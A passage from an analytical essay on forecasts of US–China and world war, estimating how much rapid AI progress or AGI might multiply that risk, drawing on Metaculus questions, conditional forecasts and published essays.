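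Clare had not yet calculated the risk of war for the United States and China alone. He said he would be somewhat surprised if his estimate came out above about one in three this century, and very surprised if it were above 50 percent. One in three over the rest of the century is about 0.5 percent a year, well under a third of the yearly rate implied by later Metaculus forecasts for the period to 2035. Clare also thought that Allison greatly overstates how often power transitions end in war.

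Clare's calculation has no term for AI, so someone could apply a speed multiplier to it without counting AI twice, except where the multiplier overlaps with fast shifts already in the historical rate. A group of five experienced forecasters discussed his 45 percent figure and arrived at 23.5 percent, about half his estimate. They considered AI, climate change and a war over Taiwan as possible causes, and discussed how nuclear weapons have changed the incentives to fight. Their lower figure doesn't mean they thought AI would make war less likely, since their disagreement with Clare about nuclear weapons could account for the whole difference.

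### How to read a multiplier from a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast gives the chance of war if some event happens and the chance if it doesn't. When both cover the same period and the probabilities are low, dividing one by the other gives the implied multiplier. For higher probabilities, the exact ratio of constant hazards is:

ln(1 − P(war if yes)) / ln(1 − P(war if no))

The forecast by Open Nuclear Network is a good example, though the condition has nothing to do with AI. The chance of a nuclear exchange by 2030 is 3.4 percent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1 percent if it doesn't, a ratio of about 3.1. The overall figure of 1.3 percent lies close to the lower one, which implies that the experts gave deployment a chance of only about 9 percent:

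0.09 × 3.4 + 0.91 × 1.1 ≈ 1.3

The overall 1.3 percent already includes some chance of deployment, so a forecaster who learned that the deployment was going ahead should multiply it by 2.6, not 3.1.

Even then, the ratio doesn't measure how much danger the deployment itself would cause. Open Nuclear Network notes that a crisis over Taiwan could trigger the deployment, and such a crisis would make nuclear war more likely whether or not the weapons arrived. A forecast conditional on fast AI would have the same problem. A government that expected war might spend heavily on AI, and the forecast would then link fast AI to war even if the AI had no effect on the chance of war.

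Metaculus has a few conditional forecasts of war before 2035, but their conditions also concern nuclear policy. One by the user will_aldred (2024) depends on an American nuclear statement about Taiwan. Its 22 forecasters put war at 5 percent whether or not the statement is made, a multiplier of 1. Another by will_aldred depends on an American sea-launched cruise missile. Its six forecasters put war at 10 percent with the condition met and 4 percent without it, a multiplier of about 2.6. With only six forecasters, one or two unusual opinions could produce that result.

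### World war after AGI

The closest published forecast to the one needed here is Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* In November 2024, its community prediction was 10 percent and the mean was 13.5 percent, from 36 forecasters. By October 2025, the community prediction was 8 percent, from 60 forecasters.

For comparison, Metaculus' question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* had a community prediction of 22 percent in September 2026, from about 3,300 forecasters. The question requires at least ten million deaths. Its 22 percent is equivalent to about 1.1 percent a year, while 8 percent over five years is about 1.7 percent a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an implied multiplier of about 1.6, or about 2 if the older figure of 10 percent is used instead of 8 percent.

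But the period to 2050 probably includes the five years after AGI. In October 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in November 2030. If it arrives then, and the risk of war is 1.7 percent in each of those five years, the risk in the remaining 18 years must average about 0.9 percent a year for the total to be 22 percent. Each of the five years after AGI would then be about 1.8 times as dangerous as each of the other years.

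"Will there have been" in the title could also include a world war that begins before AGI. The 8 percent would then cover about ten years, from October 2025 to November 2035, or 0.8 percent a year. The implied multiplier would fall to about 0.8, and the forecast would no longer suggest that AGI raises the risk.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The two groups of forecasters differ greatly in size, and a world war need not involve China. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), the series that includes the question, assumes by default that AGI has not caused human extinction. This assumption should make little difference, since forecasters put the chance of extinction within five years of AGI at only about 1 percent. A more serious problem is that a world war could delay AGI, so looking only at futures in which AGI arrives may leave out some in which war came first.

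It is also unclear how fast a power shift the forecasters had in mind. On other Metaculus questions, they expected superintelligence about 28 months after a weaker form of AGI, but world economic growth of only about 7.4 percent a year five years after AGI. That growth would be very high by recent standards, but far from explosive. A forecaster who expects a much faster shift can't use their multiplier without adjusting it.

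In a question by will_aldred (2024), 34 forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that nuclear deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI. Even if world wars happened only where deterrence had failed, the 8 percent chance of a world war would mean that only 27 percent of those failures led to one. So the forecasters seem to think deterrence could fail without a world war, perhaps because the stronger side would get its way without fighting, or because the weaker side would recognise the danger too late.

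The missing forecast, war without AGI, cannot usefully be inferred from Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence*, because the result depends too heavily on how likely forecasters think AGI is. In October 2024, the community prediction for reaching 2050 with neither AGI nor a major global conflict was 5 percent. If forecasters thought AGI had a 7 percent chance of not arriving by 2050, this would imply a 29 percent chance of major conflict without it. If they thought the chance was 10 percent, the implied chance of conflict would be 50 percent.

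### Works that put AI at the centre

The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives the widest published range for AI's effect on the risk of war. It considers a period in which AI automates scientific and technological research, and suggests that, from a very detached view, a tenfold fall in the risk might seem as likely as a tenfold rise. If the two are equally likely, the risk is multiplied by about 5 on average.

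Over several years the effect is slightly smaller. If the risk starts at 0.5 percent a year, the chance of war over ten years is 40 percent if the risk rises tenfold and about 0.5 percent if it falls tenfold. The average is 20 percent, roughly four times the 4.9 percent that an unchanged risk would give. This illustration supports only limited conclusions, because the tenfold figures don't come from data and concern all-out war in general.

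The essay then argues that the risk is more likely to rise, because rapid technological change would worsen both problems Fearon identified, commitment and private information. Leaders would also have to make decisions about weapons they barely understood. The author expects AI tools for negotiation and arms inspection to arrive after the dangers do.

The essay favours lasting slowdowns in AI progress over temporary pauses. Progress could become more explosive after a pause ended, especially if some states had kept working in secret, unless governments had used the time to reach a shared understanding of the danger. A forecaster who lowers the expected speed because of a pause might therefore have to raise it for the years afterwards.

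The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes work in which Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, recruited for their forecasting records, considered US–China escalation alongside the use of AI in nuclear command systems. One question was whether either country will have put a neural network into those systems before 2028. The work explicitly covers AI as automation in a crisis, but a forecaster could not use it to estimate the effect of a power shift.

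*AI Warning Signs* comes closer to the preventive motive, with a question on whether any state will attack or threaten another before 2030 explicitly because of the other's advances in AI. A small play-money market put the probability at 59 percent. But a threat between any two countries would count, so this figure is compatible with a very low risk of US–China war.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicts a US–China race to superintelligence. A scenario describes particular paths events could take, so whether war occurs on one of them does not measure how likely war is. A forecaster using *AI 2027* would have to estimate how likely each path is and how often it would lead to war.

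### Where AI enters the numbers

The table sorts the main forecasts by how they treat AI. The yearly rates assume a constant risk over the period of each forecast.

| Forecast | Latest figure found | Yearly rate | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war before 2035 (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL) | 15%, November 2025 | 1.8% | Possible but unstated |
| US–China conflict with at least 100 deaths before 2050 (Metaculus) | 49%, October 2025 | 2.7% | Possible but unstated |
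| US–China nuclear exchange by 2030 (Open Nuclear Network) | 1.3%, March 2026 | 0.3% | Possible but unstated |
| Any great-power war by 2100 (Clare) | 45%, about 2022 | 0.8% | Absent from the calculation |
| The same event (five forecasters responding to Clare) | 23.5% | 0.3% | Explicit, as a possible cause |
| World War III before 2050 (Metaculus) | 22%, September 2026 | 1.1% | Explicit, as a listed reason |
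| World War III by five years after AGI (Metaculus) | 8%, October 2025 | 1.7% over five years | Explicit, in the question |

Metaculus users list "AGI/ASI coming soon" among the factors that make a world war before 2050 more likely (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Nobody has estimated how much this factor adds, so it could account for one of the 22 percentage points or ten. The question about war before 2035 had no listed factors in November 2025. Its forecasters may still have considered AI carefully, since regular Metaculus users often see questions about AGI.

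The Forecasting Research Institute seems well placed to fill the gap. Williams, Karger and colleagues collected expert forecasts of nuclear risk for the institute in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The institute also runs a three-year panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters, which it describes in *Introducing LEAP*. Searches turned up no question from the panel about US–China war, though a search can miss one in a large survey.

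### Track records on rare wars

Past accuracy is little help in choosing between forecasters who disagree about the risk of great-power war. If one puts the risk at 1 percent a year and another applies an AI multiplier of 2 to get 2 percent, ten years of peace would favour the lower forecast by only about 1.1 to 1. It would take almost 300 years of peace to favour it by 20 to 1. Even a war in the first year would favour the higher forecast by only 2 to 1.

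Long-range forecasts also take a long time to test. In 2022 and 2023, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analyzed forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-moving changes in world politics. If testing an AI multiplier took that long, the result would come too late to be of much use to the forecaster.

Forecasters can build a track record on more frequent events. If someone gives each of 1,000 independent events a 1 percent chance, about ten should happen, and 20 would suggest that the forecasts were too low. CFR's survey can be tested within a year. If the experts were right to give each of 28 scenarios at least a 50 percent chance, about 14 or more should occur. Good results on such questions would be a reason to take someone's judgment seriously, but someone who predicts border incidents very well could still be wrong about how governments would react to superintelligence.

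A better test would use events that should come before a preventive war. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled forecasters to find questions whose answers would change people's minds about the risk from AI. They produced 75 questions and measured how informative participants expected each to be about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

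Researchers could do the same for war by asking, for example, whether Chinese officials will say publicly before 2029 that American AI threatens their nuclear deterrent. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 20 percent chance, and puts the chance of war within ten years at 10 percent if officials make the statement and 5 percent if they don't, for an overall estimate of 6 percent. By 2029 everyone would know whether officials had made the statement, and after enough questions of this kind the forecaster would have a track record. But nobody would have tested the forecaster's judgment that war is twice as likely if officials make the statement.
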